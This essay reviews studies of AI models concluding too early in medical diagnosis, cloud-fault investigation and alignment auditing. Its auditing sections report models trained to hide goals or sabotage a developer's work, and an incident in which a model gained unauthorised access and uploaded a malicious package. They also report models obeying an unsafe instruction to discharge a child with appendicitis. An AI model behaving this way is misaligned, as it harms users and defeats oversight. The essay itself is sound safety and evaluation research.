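An earlier study, *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025), did include this comparison. The researchers turned published case reports into oral exams like those medical students take. The model questions and examines a simulated patient, gives a provisional diagnosis, orders tests and then gives a final diagnosis. In a separate condition, it receives all the information at once. The researchers compared six models on 934 cases: Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1,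 o4-mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen 3.

When the models were given all the case information, they put the correct diagnosis first in 47% to 69% of cases. When they had to gather the information themselves, that fell to 16% to 35%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in both conditions, but its accuracy still fell from 69% to 35%. The models stopped well before running out of turns. They could make up to 15 requests for history and examination, but even the model that made the most averaged only 4.4. DeepSeek-R1 averaged two, and then ordered an average of 1.5 sets of tests out of a possible six.

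The true gap is probably smaller, because a correct diagnosis in the oral exam counted only if the model had also ordered at least one relevant test to support it. This rule did not apply when the model had all the information. The gap also shrinks when closely related diagnoses are accepted. The models then scored 65% to 75% in the oral exam and 90% to 94% with full information, which is still a difference of 18 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model.

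Chiu and colleagues then had an AI model sort the failures by cause. It attributed 348 to poor initial hypotheses, 291 (about 39%) to premature closure, 90 to inadequate testing and nine to errors in diagnostic codes. Labels like these warrant the same caution as those in OncoRounds.

One of their examples shows how a correct diagnosis can still be premature. A 28-year-old man had sudden, severe pain in his upper abdomen. The agent assigned a 70% probability to pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas, and 20% to a stomach or duodenal ulcer. Blood tests confirmed pancreatitis, and the agent raised its confidence to 100% and finished. It had said an abdominal ultrasound was indicated but never ordered one. The patient did have pancreatitis, but the cause was an ulcer, the hypothesis the agent had dropped. The ulcer had narrowed the duodenum and blocked the outlet of the pancreas.

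In another case, the agent suspected a stroke in the brainstem. In its trace, it described an MRI scan as ideal for finding one, but it ordered only a CT scan, which detects roughly 41% of strokes in that part of the brain. The CT scan showed no new damage, and the agent changed its leading diagnosis to a transient ischaemic attack, a temporary blockage that leaves no lasting injury. The man had actually had a stroke. Chiu and colleagues classify this as inadequate testing, but it is also a good example of stopping early, because the agent knew which test it needed.

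These results make it unlikely that missing knowledge is the whole explanation, but they don't rule that out, because recognising a disease from a full set of findings takes less knowledge than working out which findings to ask for. Mamede and colleagues made a similar point about doctors who can't tell look-alike diseases apart.

Four clinicians gave provisional diagnoses for 14 cases, and their top three included the right answer 68% of the time, compared with 52% for the models. The sample is too small to estimate the difference reliably, but the results suggest that the cases were hard for everyone, so some of the models' errors in the oral exam were unavoidable.

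### When the right answer is not to answer

Handler and colleagues tested models that couldn't investigate but could decline to answer. The researchers took 990 multiple-choice questions from two medical exam collections, MedQA from the United States and AfriMed-QA from African medical schools, and removed the correct option from half of them. The instructions let a model abstain if none of the options was appropriate. Choosing an option anyway counted as a false action.

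The five models had extensive medical knowledge and did well when the correct option was listed. When it wasn't, they still picked an option from the list about 70% of the time.

The researchers then used two sets of open-ended questions with marking criteria written by physicians: 861 conversations selected from HealthBench, a test of health advice, and 191 adversarial queries that physicians had written to provoke unsafe answers. The researchers ran every test twice, with an ordinary prompt and with a safety prompt. For the exam questions, the safety prompt told the model to abstain unless it was "highly confident" that an option was clearly correct. For the open-ended questions, it told the model to recommend immediate care if the situation might be urgent, and to express uncertainty if it lacked the information to give safe advice.

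The table gives the rate of premature closure, as the researchers define it, before and after the safety prompt:

| Test | Claude Opus 4.7 | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 81% → 65% | 78% → 53% | 55% → 48% | 64% → 42% | 75% → 29% |
| AfriMed-QA | 82% → 66% | 74% → 48% | 53% → 45% | 68% → 47% | 73% → 34% |
| HealthBench | 25% → 19% | 45% → 38% | 34% → 28% | 21% → 16% | 24% → 16% |
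| Adversarial queries | 59% → 51% | 91% → 82% | 77% → 62% | 74% → 54% | 90% → 76% |

A safety prompt of a couple of sentences helped every model on every test, so part of the problem is a default that developers can easily change. On the exam questions, the prompt cut the average rate of false action from about 70% to 48%. Grok 3 improved the most, but it also lost accuracy on the questions that did have a correct option, which suggests it became too reluctant to answer. The other four models lost only about one percentage point on average. On HealthBench questions that contained enough information, the prompt didn't make the models ask for clarification or refer patients onward more often.

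The prompt still left plenty of failures, and all five models gave in to more than half of the adversarial queries even with it.

Claude Opus 4.7 was the worst of the five models on both sets of exam questions but the best on the adversarial queries. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best on the exam questions but second worst on HealthBench. If all these tests measured a single tendency to settle too early, the rankings should agree more closely.

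The tests probably measure several things. An exam question with the right answer removed shows whether a model will leave a question open when it has permission to, which an investigative agent also needs to do. It doesn't show whether the model would stop an investigation early, because the model already has all the evidence it will get.

The adversarial queries fit the concept of premature closure least well. One describes a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and instructs the model to write notes sending the child home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 complied under both prompts, and the models' notes sometimes named appendicitis as the most likely diagnosis. In those cases, the model had the right diagnosis but made the dangerous mistake of following an unsafe instruction.

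In one of the HealthBench examples, a patient mentioned recurring hand tremors and gave little other information. Grok 3 responded with a detailed list of possible causes, gave some interim advice, and suggested a follow-up appointment. Handler and colleagues use this to illustrate premature closure because the model answered without enough context. In the diagnostic sense, it is almost the reverse, since a list of possible causes keeps the alternatives open. A clarifying question would have been more useful to the patient, and the model could have asked one and still given the list.

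The definitions also affect the results on urgency. On average, the models closed prematurely on 81% of questions that lacked important information but seemed harmless, and on only 19% of those that lacked information and might be urgent. The researchers suggest that models respond to signs of danger more readily than to missing information. This may well be true, but the two kinds of question were scored differently. In the seemingly harmless cases, a model failed if it answered without asking for clarification. In the potentially urgent ones, it failed if it gave advice without directing the patient to appropriate care, so it could pass without asking anything.

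The overall HealthBench average of 30%, by contrast, understates how often models answer too soon when information is missing. 250 of the 861 questions contained enough information for a direct answer, so models could hardly fail those by answering too soon. Leaving them out would raise the average to roughly 42%.

### Are newer models better?

Models seem to be improving. In OncoRounds, newer models tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.51 between release date and score. The best of them also recovered well from poor starts, even under the stricter marking of the last round. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its initial diagnoses that were wrong or partly correct, and Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of eight. Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14.

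Opus 4.5 also made more requests than any other model, averaging 12 in the first round and three in the last. That fits the idea that thorough investigation helps a model correct early mistakes, but the evidence is weak because there were only six mistakes to correct.

Braitsch and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that larger models alone are unlikely to solve the problem and calling the top score of 68% a "ceiling". But the best result so far is only a ceiling if later models fail to beat it, and newer models do better in their own data. The near-perfect recovery of the two Opus models also counts against a fixed limit.

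Newer models don't always do better, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the newest models in OncoRounds, and it fixed none of its nine poor starts. Its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, fixed two out of seven and had a higher overall score. Claude Opus 4.7 came out after both Opus models that recovered well, and it had the highest rate of false action in the tests by Handler and colleagues. The Opus results don't contradict each other, because a model can be good at revising a diagnosis when new evidence arrives and still be bad at declining to give one.

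All of these models now have newer competitors. The most recent ones in OncoRounds date from February 2026, and Handler and colleagues finished testing in April, so the measured rates probably don't apply exactly to the models people use today. But newer models may still have the weakness. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Bi and colleagues tested on accident investigations, is newer than any Gemini model in these medical studies, and it still closed cases that the official investigators had left undetermined.

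## Do AI agents settle too early when they investigate software failures or other AI models?

Agents investigating software failures or hidden behaviour in other AI models do settle on early hypotheses, and in the largest study they were wrong more often when they did. They also overlook or misread evidence available to them, and did so even in a test that didn't let them stop early.

### Simulated cloud failures

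That study, by Riddell and colleagues, catalogues reasoning failures, including the two that the checkout agent showed. They ran 48,000 simulated investigations of faults in two online systems, one a demonstration shop. Each case had a single fault, such as a program using too much memory or a server running out of disk space. The agent received the alerts the fault set off and had to return three possible causes, ranked from most to least likely.

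The researchers compared three workflows. In the first, the model used the ReAct loop, with tools for exploring a map of the system's components. In the second, it wrote a plan and adjusted it as results came in. In the third, it had no tools and answered in a single pass from the alerts and the complete map. All six models were open models that a company can run on its own computers, from Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) to Command R+ (104 billion).

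None of the models did well. The best, Qwen 3 32B, included the right component and fault type among its three hypotheses in at most 36% of cases on the simpler system and 9% on the more complex one. Random guessing would achieve 6% and 0.4%.

Working step by step rarely improved these scores. In the simulated medical exams, models lost a lot of accuracy when they had to gather the information themselves, but the cloud agents stood to lose less accuracy this way because they started with the alerts. Their tools mostly showed how the components were connected.

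The small model Qwen 3 4B explored the map in only 23% of its ReAct runs, while the other models did so in about 95% of theirs. It was still nearly as good as Qwen 3 32B at naming the component and the type of fault, but it almost never gave a possible route by which the fault had spread. Its failure to look further would have mattered little to an engineer who only wanted to know which program to restart, but an engineer trying to understand the outage would have been misled. The study is therefore better evidence of how agents use the information they have than of when they stop looking for more.

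### Anchoring and wrong answers

Riddell and colleagues had GPT-5 label 3,073 of the traces for reasoning failures. They told it to mark anchoring when an agent had an opportunity to explore but considered fewer than two reasonable alternatives and went straight to a definite cause. One example in the instructions is an agent that plans to check where three programs are running, checks one, and never checks the other two. The label therefore covers search satisficing and premature closure as well as anchoring in the narrow sense.

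When GPT-5 had marked anchoring, the agent was right less often than when it hadn't, by at least 15 percentage points and at least 45% in relative terms. This held for identifying the fault's location, its type, and both together. Three other failures were associated with drops of about this size: repeating the same reasoning without progress, selecting evidence arbitrarily, and keeping a claim that later evidence had contradicted.

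These figures don't show that anchoring caused the wrong answers. A confusing case or a weak model might make an agent both less likely to think of alternatives and more likely to be wrong. Llama 3.2 and Command R+ had more failures of this general kind than the Qwen models, and both were less accurate than Qwen 3 32B in every workflow. The average trace also contained about five different failures, so it's hard to tell what any one of them contributed.

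The labels could also be affected by hindsight bias. Every agent had to submit three hypotheses, so whether it had considered enough "reasonable" alternatives was partly a matter of opinion, and GPT-5 had access to the true cause when it judged this. Its instructions warned against marking a failure just because the agent was wrong. Two of the researchers also reviewed 30 of the labelled traces, and the reported agreement was 0.92, far higher than among Zwaan's physicians. But detailed rules can produce high agreement without removing hindsight bias.

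In another part of the study, which comes closer to an experiment on misleading cues, the researchers repeated the investigations with one kind of alert removed. The agents generally became less accurate without error messages or without measurements such as memory use, but they usually became more accurate, by up to about 7 percentage points, without alerts about calls between programs. The researchers noticed that models given these alerts focused on which program had called which and ignored other connections, such as which server a program was running on. Because the researchers controlled what the agents saw, we can be fairly confident that the alerts themselves reduced accuracy. It's less clear that they did so by fixing the agents' attention on those calls, since the alerts were also numerous and noisy and may have buried more useful ones.

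### Three hypotheses, whether or not the agent has three

Oddly, when agents were required to give three hypotheses, those that GPT-5 marked for relying on weak evidence were right more often than those it didn't mark. The same was true of agents that blamed the component where a symptom appeared.

Correct answers could also receive the mark because of how they were scored. An answer counted as correct if any of its three hypotheses was right, and it received the mark if any of them was poorly supported. An agent could therefore put the right cause first and still receive the mark for adding two weak ones to complete the list. Riddell and colleagues saw models "reach" for second and third hypotheses in this way when the task required them.

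So a list of three causes doesn't show that the agent seriously considered three. If the checkout agent had been required to add two alternatives to its memory-leak diagnosis, it might have written "network problem" and "disk fault" without checking either, and still never have thought of the lock. Telling an agent to list alternatives doesn't guarantee that it will investigate them, though whether such lists help the people who read them is a separate question.

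The rates in this study probably don't apply to the best current agents. The researchers chose models that companies could run privately, and all six are small or old by today's standards. Real outages can also have several faults at once, which would make settling on a single explanation even riskier.

### Looking for a hidden goal

An alignment audit is a search for hidden or unintended behaviour in an AI model. In July 2025, Anthropic described three agents it had built to help with such audits. One of them, the investigator, could talk to the model being audited, search its training data, and use interpretability tools, which extract information from a model's internal activity.

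Anthropic tested the investigator on a model that researchers had trained to pursue a secret goal. Three out of four human teams had found the goal in the same challenge earlier, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The investigator found it in 13% of its runs. Anthropic reports that the investigator struggled with "fixating on early hypotheses".

An agent investigating this model could easily settle too early. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Boyer, 2025), a set of notes on the project, describes a target with 53 biases, including a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. An agent that discovers the chocolate preference has found a real bias, but it's a symptom, like the checkout agent's memory graph. The agent still has to find out why the model has so many strange habits.

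To address this, Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel, each starting from scratch, and combined their findings in an outer loop. Boyer describes a "super-agent" that starts with ten randomly chosen reports from earlier runs and then conducts its own investigation. Pooling the findings raised the success rate from 13% to 42%.

Separate runs help because an agent that fixates on chocolate can't influence another that happens to start with a better lead. Most runs were wrong, so the super-agent had to recognise a good lead among many bad ones rather than choose the most common conclusion.

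It seems to have missed quite a few. If each of the ten reports had a 13% chance of containing the right answer, the chance that at least one of them did was

1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75.

The super-agent, which pooled earlier agents' reports, succeeded only 42% of the time. The calculation is rough because the reports may have come from runs with a different success rate, but it suggests that in many of the failures, an earlier agent had already found the answer and the super-agent didn't recognise it.

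The improvement also doesn't tell us how many of the original failures were due to fixation. Pooling costs far more than a single run: Boyer puts each run at three to eight hours, so ten reports represent 30 to 80 hours of work. Some of the gain might have come from the extra effort alone. A comparison with one agent that worked for the same total time would help to separate the two. (Other ways of making agents consider alternatives come later.)

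Both percentages may be too high, because Anthropic used the same challenge to develop and test the investigator. Anthropic took precautions against tailoring the agent to this case, but acknowledges that the results may not be representative. The model's goal was also artificial, and a real model's unwanted behaviour might be easier or harder to find.

Another of the three agents avoids early commitment in a different way. It holds hundreds of conversations with the model in parallel to see whether anything concerning comes up, instead of pursuing one hypothesis in depth. It found seven out of ten behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models. According to Boyer, it tried each of 255 starting instructions twice and kept the 60 most concerning conversations. A person then has to read these and decide which matter. This agent is less likely to miss something because of a bad first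 guess, but the reviewer has to do much of the diagnosis.

### A test that doesn't allow early stopping

AuditBench is a larger set of such challenges. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each of its 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit to it. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool.

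The researchers kept prompting the agent to continue until it had written 25,000 tokens (very roughly 19,000 words), then asked it for ten predictions. The run counted as a success if any of the ten described the hidden behaviour. According to a summary by Sheshadri and colleagues, the agent also kept a research log and a list of candidate behaviours throughout. Because the agent could not finish early or get stuck with a single conclusion, the test largely removes premature closure.

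The agent still often missed the hidden behaviour, even though it was made to continue and could name ten suspects. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best extra tool.

Some behaviours never appeared in the conversations. For example, one set of models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but behaved normally with everyone else. An agent that never poses as one of those researchers won't see this behaviour, however long it investigates.

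In other cases, the agent had a suitable tool and hardly used it. One tool let it give the target raw text to continue outside the usual chat format, which can reveal things that a model hides in conversation. The agent never used it in two thirds of the runs where it was available. When the researchers had a second model generate varied texts and run them automatically, the agent's success rate rose from about 35% to 58%, with most of the gain on targets that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The agent could have gathered this evidence itself, but it tended to continue with the method it had started with.

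### Borrowed hypotheses

One AuditBench tool works much like the planted diagnosis in Meyer's experiment. It let the investigator read summaries of conversations that Petri, another auditing agent, had already had with the target. Petri's standard instructions focus on opportunities for serious sabotage, which had little to do with most of the hidden behaviours.

| | Chat alone | With Petri's summaries |
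|---|---|---|
| Success across all behaviours | 35.5% | 30.9% |
| Found: withholding information to protect animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |
| Found: deferring to users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |

The summaries helped with some behaviours and hurt with others. Agents that read them asked the target about a third as many questions as agents with chat alone. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as whether the target was trying to preserve itself, which agents without the summaries almost never considered. Since the same agent investigated the same targets with and without the summaries, this is good evidence that an outside hypothesis can redirect an investigation.

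Whether that counts as anchoring depends on how good the borrowed idea is. Reading a colleague's summaries is sensible, and they more than doubled the agents' success rate at finding the behaviour of deferring to users. But the agents wrongly let the summaries replace their own exploration, which would have found the animal welfare behaviour nearly every time.

A technique for making the target more honest reduced the agents' success rate even more, to 22.3%. It alters the target's internal activity while it answers, and this often produced confessions to faults the target didn't have. The agents then pursued these false confessions.

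Agents also misinterpreted evidence they already had. One group of models grew much more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy, the tendency to please or flatter the user. More time wouldn't necessarily have helped, because they needed a better hypothesis for the same evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that checking a hypothesis is easier than generating the right one from many possibilities. They also expect that more capable agents may need less help from their tools, and Haiku 4.5 was far from the most capable model even in early 2026.

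An agent can also hold on to an assumption that people have given it. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to it. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation and uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Researchers later showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its actions. This differs from fixing on one's own hypothesis, because the false premise came from the people who set the task and deserved some weight at first. The model also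 had a reason to keep believing it, because doing so let it continue the task. Stronger hints that the system was real made the model more likely to mention the possibility but didn't make it stop, so a mistaken belief can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, and regrets that its July account relied on what the models said they believed.

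### A person who read the transcripts

A conclusion can also be wrong after the agent has found the right evidence. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to evade an audit. They added two harmless versions, and an auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of test conversations. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to work out which models were the saboteurs.

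He identified all five models correctly. He gave each saboteur a more than 97% chance of trying to sabotage Anthropic, and each harmless model a less than 50% chance. The agent's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

The agent almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, so it had not stopped looking too soon. In one conversation, a saboteur mentioned its "actual hidden goal" in its private reasoning. But the agent dropped this evidence when it condensed thousands of conversations into one report. The sabotage didn't show in the average scores either, possibly because even the harmless models behaved erratically and scored badly.

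Someone who read only the report would have cleared two saboteurs. Bowman found them by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour, and those with high scores for bizarre behaviour were especially useful. He didn't have to read all 2,100 transcripts because the agent had already scored each one. This divides the work better than asking the reviewer to trust the conclusion or repeat the whole investigation.

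The test involved only one auditor and five models, and in some ways it was harder than a normal audit. Treutlein and colleagues note that the agent would have caught all three saboteurs by itself if the harmless models had behaved as well as Anthropic's released Claude model. But the test was easier in a more important way, because all the saboteurs sometimes did things that nobody could mistake for an accident. A model that made only small, honest-looking errors would be much harder to catch, even for a careful reader, because no single transcript would reveal the sabotage.

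## Why do models conclude before the evidence is sufficient?

Models often conclude early because they misjudge when they have enough evidence. In many of these cases, they could have named the right diagnosis if they had waited. Experiments on small models show that training can create this habit or largely remove it, but the cause in leading models is less certain.

The best evidence on when models conclude comes from MedEVM, a test introduced in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026). It has 1,050 cases from published medical reports, each with ten possible diagnoses. The model receives one finding per turn, such as a symptom or a test result, and either answers or waits for the next one. An answer is final, and a model that is still waiting after the last finding fails the case. The model can't choose what to look at next, so the test isolates the decision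 to stop.

### The sufficiency boundary

One MedEVM patient is a 56-year-old man who has been losing hearing in his right ear for a year. Over the first eight turns, the model learns that he had surgery on that ear 21 years ago, that his eardrum is dull and thick, and that surgeons have now found a clay-like substance and thick brown fluid behind it. The ninth finding is a microscope slide showing a tangled mass of branching fungal threads, which identifies the problem as a ball of fungus in his middle ear.

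The ninth turn is the sufficiency boundary in this case, the first point at which the evidence rules out every listed diagnosis but the right one. If *R*(*t*) is the set of diagnoses that are still possible after turn *t*, and *y* is the right one, the boundary *b* is

*b* = the smallest *t* for which *R*(*t*) = {*y*}.

Let *a*(*t*) be 1 if the model answers at turn *t* and 0 if it waits. Let *s*(*t*) be 1 if the evidence is sufficient, meaning that *t* is at least *b*, and 0 if it isn't. The two timing errors are then

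premature submission = *a*(*t*) × (1 − *s*(*t*))

delayed submission = (1 − *a*(*t*)) × *s*(*t*).

A model that answers at turn seven has submitted prematurely, even if it correctly guesses the fungus, while one that waits at turn nine has delayed. Neither formula depends on whether the diagnosis is right, so the researchers measure accuracy separately.

### Too early, too late or never

The researchers told nine models to answer as soon as the evidence left only one diagnosis. They also ran seven of the models in reasoning mode, in which a model writes out its thinking before it acts. The last two columns of the table cover only the cases that a model answered early without reasoning mode. They show its accuracy on those cases when it answered early and when the researchers made it wait.

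| Model | Answered early | Answered early, reasoning mode | Never answered | Early answers correct | Correct after forced waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 99.1% | 99.7% | 0.0% | 10.4% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 78.6% | 99.7% | 1.1% | 19.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 35.3% | 99.6% | 18.1% | 32.6% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 49.7% | 99.6% | 5.2% | 32.6% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 41.0% | 94.9% | 9.9% | 43.2% | 81.4% |
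| Qwen3.8 27B | 36.6% | 94.1% | 8.9% | 47.1% | 82.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 24.6% | 97.3% | 37.4% | 37.2% | 69.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8% | not tested | 33.7% | 45.8% | 79.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17.0% | not tested | 30.9% | 45.5% | 77.0% |

The boundary is a strict standard because it requires the evidence to rule out all nine alternatives. A sensible doctor might commit well before that point, at 95% confidence. But even that lower threshold wouldn't justify the models' early answers. Every model got fewer than half of them right, and Qwen3 8B did about as well as random guessing among ten options.

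Stronger models often made the opposite mistake of not answering at all. The two Kimi models and DeepSeek V4 Flash answered early least often, but they left about a third of the cases unanswered. Claude Opus 4.8, which the researchers tested later along with a control system for this problem, answered early in 11% of cases, never answered in 60%, and was right in 34%.

These rates depend heavily on how the researchers ran the test. In that later comparison, Kimi K2.6 answered early in 49.6% of cases instead of 17.0%, and left only 5.3% unanswered, so the broad pattern of mistimed answers is more reliable than any one model's figure.

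### More reasoning, earlier answers

With reasoning mode on, models almost always answered early, even those that had usually waited without it. DeepSeek V4 Flash's rate of early answers rose from 24.6% to 97.3%, and its accuracy fell from 70.5% to 28.5%. Accuracy also fell in five of the other six models. Qwen3 8B, 14B and 32B ended up with accuracy between 11% and 14%, so they must have been answering with very little evidence.

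The models also became more overconfident. Feng and colleagues estimated each model's confidence from the probability it gave to each of the ten answer letters. In reasoning mode, the six Qwen models gave their first choice a probability more than 99 percentage points higher than their second, on average, although most of their answers were wrong. However, the researchers measured this after the model had written its reasoning. If the reasoning had already concluded that the answer was C, a probability near 100% for C may show only that the model was about to repeat that conclusion.

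### Did the models know the answer?

When models were still waiting at the boundary, they gave the right diagnosis an average probability of 0.70 to 0.86, depending on the model. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have the relevant knowledge but fail to act on it at the right time.

That average leaves out every case in which the model had already answered, and those may have been the ones it understood least. For those cases, the researchers therefore showed each model the evidence up to the boundary in a fresh conversation. Where the early answer had been wrong, the model now ranked the right diagnosis first in 49% to 78% of cases, so waiting would have been enough to avoid those mistakes. In the rest, the model couldn't identify the disease even with sufficient evidence.

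The forced-waiting experiment tested this more directly. The researchers reran the cases in which a model had answered early, blocked every answer before the boundary, and removed the blocked answers from the conversation. From the boundary on, the model could answer or wait. Accuracy on these cases rose by 30 to 48 percentage points, with 33% to 51% of cases going from wrong to right and only 2% to 6% going from right to wrong. Across the whole test, the gain was about 45 points for Qwen3 8B but only 5 for each Kimi model, because the Kimi models had answered early much less often.

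### The same findings in another order

To test whether order matters, the researchers shuffled the findings before the boundary and left the rest in place. The outcome changed in 29% to 53% of comparisons, depending on the model. A model that stops early sees different findings in each version, so a different answer can be reasonable, and these changes alone are not strong evidence of anchoring on whatever comes first. When the model reached the boundary in both versions, and so had seen the same evidence, the outcome differed in only 4% to 21% of comparisons.

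Some of that remaining difference is probably instability. When the researchers kept the evidence in order and only reassigned the letters A to J among the diagnoses, 10% to 29% of outcomes changed.

Misleading evidence had a clearer effect. In 318 cases, the researchers inserted a finding that pointed weakly or strongly to one wrong diagnosis. For the man with the fungus, the strong version was a pressure test of the eardrum that suggested ordinary fluid behind it. When the finding came early, the strong version lowered accuracy by up to 27 percentage points more than the weak one. After seeing all the genuine evidence, the models still gave the wrong diagnosis a probability 4 to 13 points higher.

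Misleading findings raised the models' belief in the wrong diagnosis by a median of 20 points when inserted early and 26 points when inserted just after the boundary. The comparison is rough because the models had seen different amounts of evidence at those points, but it gives no sign that early findings had a greater immediate effect. The models seem too easily swayed by misleading evidence whenever it comes.

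### How far to trust the boundary

Three AI models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6, marked the boundaries, and the researchers kept only the cases where all three chose the same turn. Five graduate students with medical backgrounds then checked 200 cases and judged 94% of the boundaries accurate by majority vote. An error of a turn or two wouldn't change the results much, since Qwen3 8B was still premature in 96% of cases when the researchers counted answers up to two turns early as on time.

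A more serious concern is that requiring exact agreement selects for cases with one decisive finding that arrives late, like the microscope slide. The average boundary is at turn 21 of about 26. In many real investigations, evidence builds up gradually, so experts might reasonably disagree about when to stop.

Opus 4.8 had correctly marked the point at which the evidence became sufficient in every one of these cases, yet when it took the test, it usually failed to answer at all. When marking, it had the advantage of seeing the whole sequence of findings. Still, recognising that point seems to be a different skill from acting on it while the evidence is coming in.

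MedEVM also has no penalty for waiting, so under the stopping rule in the first section, a model should wait as long as any useful doubt remains. This makes early answers harder to excuse and most delays harmless. A model that answers three turns after the boundary has disobeyed its instructions, but no patient is worse off. Caution does harm only when the model never answers. When an agent investigates a failed checkout, however, each further check uses time or resources, and MedEVM can't show how well a model would take that into account.

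Forced waiting shows how much accuracy the models lost by stopping early, but it isn't a usable remedy because it relies on the answer key to let the model conclude at a boundary that no real agent could know in advance. It also doesn't show that the exact boundary matters, since making every model wait until turn 20 might have achieved much of the same gain. Comparing forced waiting with that cruder rule would help test this.

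### Trained to give an answer

One possible cause is that models learn mainly from complete cases with a definite answer. Bi and colleagues provide the best evidence for this, because they changed the training examples and measured the result. They trained a small Qwen model on 545 worked investigations, some of which closed the case and others left it open. The share of undetermined test cases that the model left open rose from 19% to 93.5%. When they trained it without the open cases, it left none open. A version trained on half the full set still left 93.5% open, so having fewer examples doesn't explain the difference.

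The training hardly changed how often the model named the right cause, which was 54% of cases before and 56% afterwards. This supports the view that finding the cause and stopping at the right time are separate skills. But the trained model became too cautious, closing only 45% of the cases that had an established cause.

Rewards could have a similar effect. Many models learn partly by trial and error, with a score for each attempt. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing. Guessing can then only help, so the model learns always to answer. Now suppose a wrong answer loses 1 point. With probability *p* of being right, answering is worth

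*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

on average, so it beats "I don't know" whenever *p* is above one half. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this scheme sets the same 50% threshold for every question. That is far too low when mistakes are expensive. To make a model hold out for 90% confidence, a wrong answer would have to lose 9 points.

Experiments on small models confirm that rewards matter this much. In *KARL* (2026), scoring Llama 3.1 8B only on whether it was right made its answers more accurate, but the model stopped declining to answer entirely. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model declined to answer about 3% of the time before training. Two formulas for scoring confidence raised that rate to around 99%, and a third cut it to below 1%.

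Most of these experiments concern whether to answer a single question, which is simpler than deciding whether to continue an investigation. Bi and colleagues, however, rewarded the decision to close a case, giving 1 point for the right decision and subtracting 1 for the wrong one. Their model, which had been overcautious, then closed 81% of the cases that had an established cause, up from 45%, and still left 85% of the undetermined cases open.

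Incentives like these would help explain why models chose an answer about 70% of the time in Handler and colleagues' tests, even though no option was correct and they could abstain. They might also explain why reasoning mode makes models answer early, if models learn to reason mostly on problems that have a definite answer. But this is a guess. The experiments show that examples and rewards can produce the habit in small models, but nobody outside the companies that make the leading models can check how much examples and rewards contributed to it in those models.

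### Losing track over many turns

Models also become less accurate when information arrives in pieces. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split up the instructions for 600 tasks, such as writing a short program or solving a maths problem. One problem asked how long a boy would need to make 60 snowballs if some kept melting. In the split version, a simulated user first asked when the boy would be ready for the snowball fight, then supplied the numbers one message at a time.

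Across 15 models, performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions came in pieces over several messages. Splitting the instructions didn't remove anything important, because models given all the pieces in one message kept 95% of their original performance. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others.

On the coding and maths tasks, models scored an average of 30.9 out of 100 when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. Every model did better when it waited, so the gap isn't just a difference between strong and weak models. But models might also wait more often on problems they understand well, so the comparison doesn't prove that answering early caused the low scores.

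An early attempt in these conversations isn't quite premature closure either, because the models didn't know that more information was coming and a wrong attempt didn't end the conversation. A person who asks a chatbot a vague question often wants a provisional answer. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the models can do the task but misread what the user wants. If that is right, the problem may be smaller for an agent that starts with a clear question and gets its evidence from tools.

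Newer models still lose accuracy, but perhaps less than older ones. When Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test for *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 0.137 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the much older GPT-4o lost 0.193. At least one of the models that look up documents in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) kept nearly all of its single-message performance. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 to 59.0 in later turns, although this may be because follow-up questions are harder to answer.

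### Reading its own words

One of Laban's experiments suggests that some of this loss may come from the model rereading its own earlier messages. After giving GPT-4o the instructions in pieces, the simulated user repeated all of them in a final message. GPT-4o scored 76.6, compared with 90.9 when it received the pieces in a single message with no earlier conversation. It had the same information both times, so the earlier conversation must have lowered its score.

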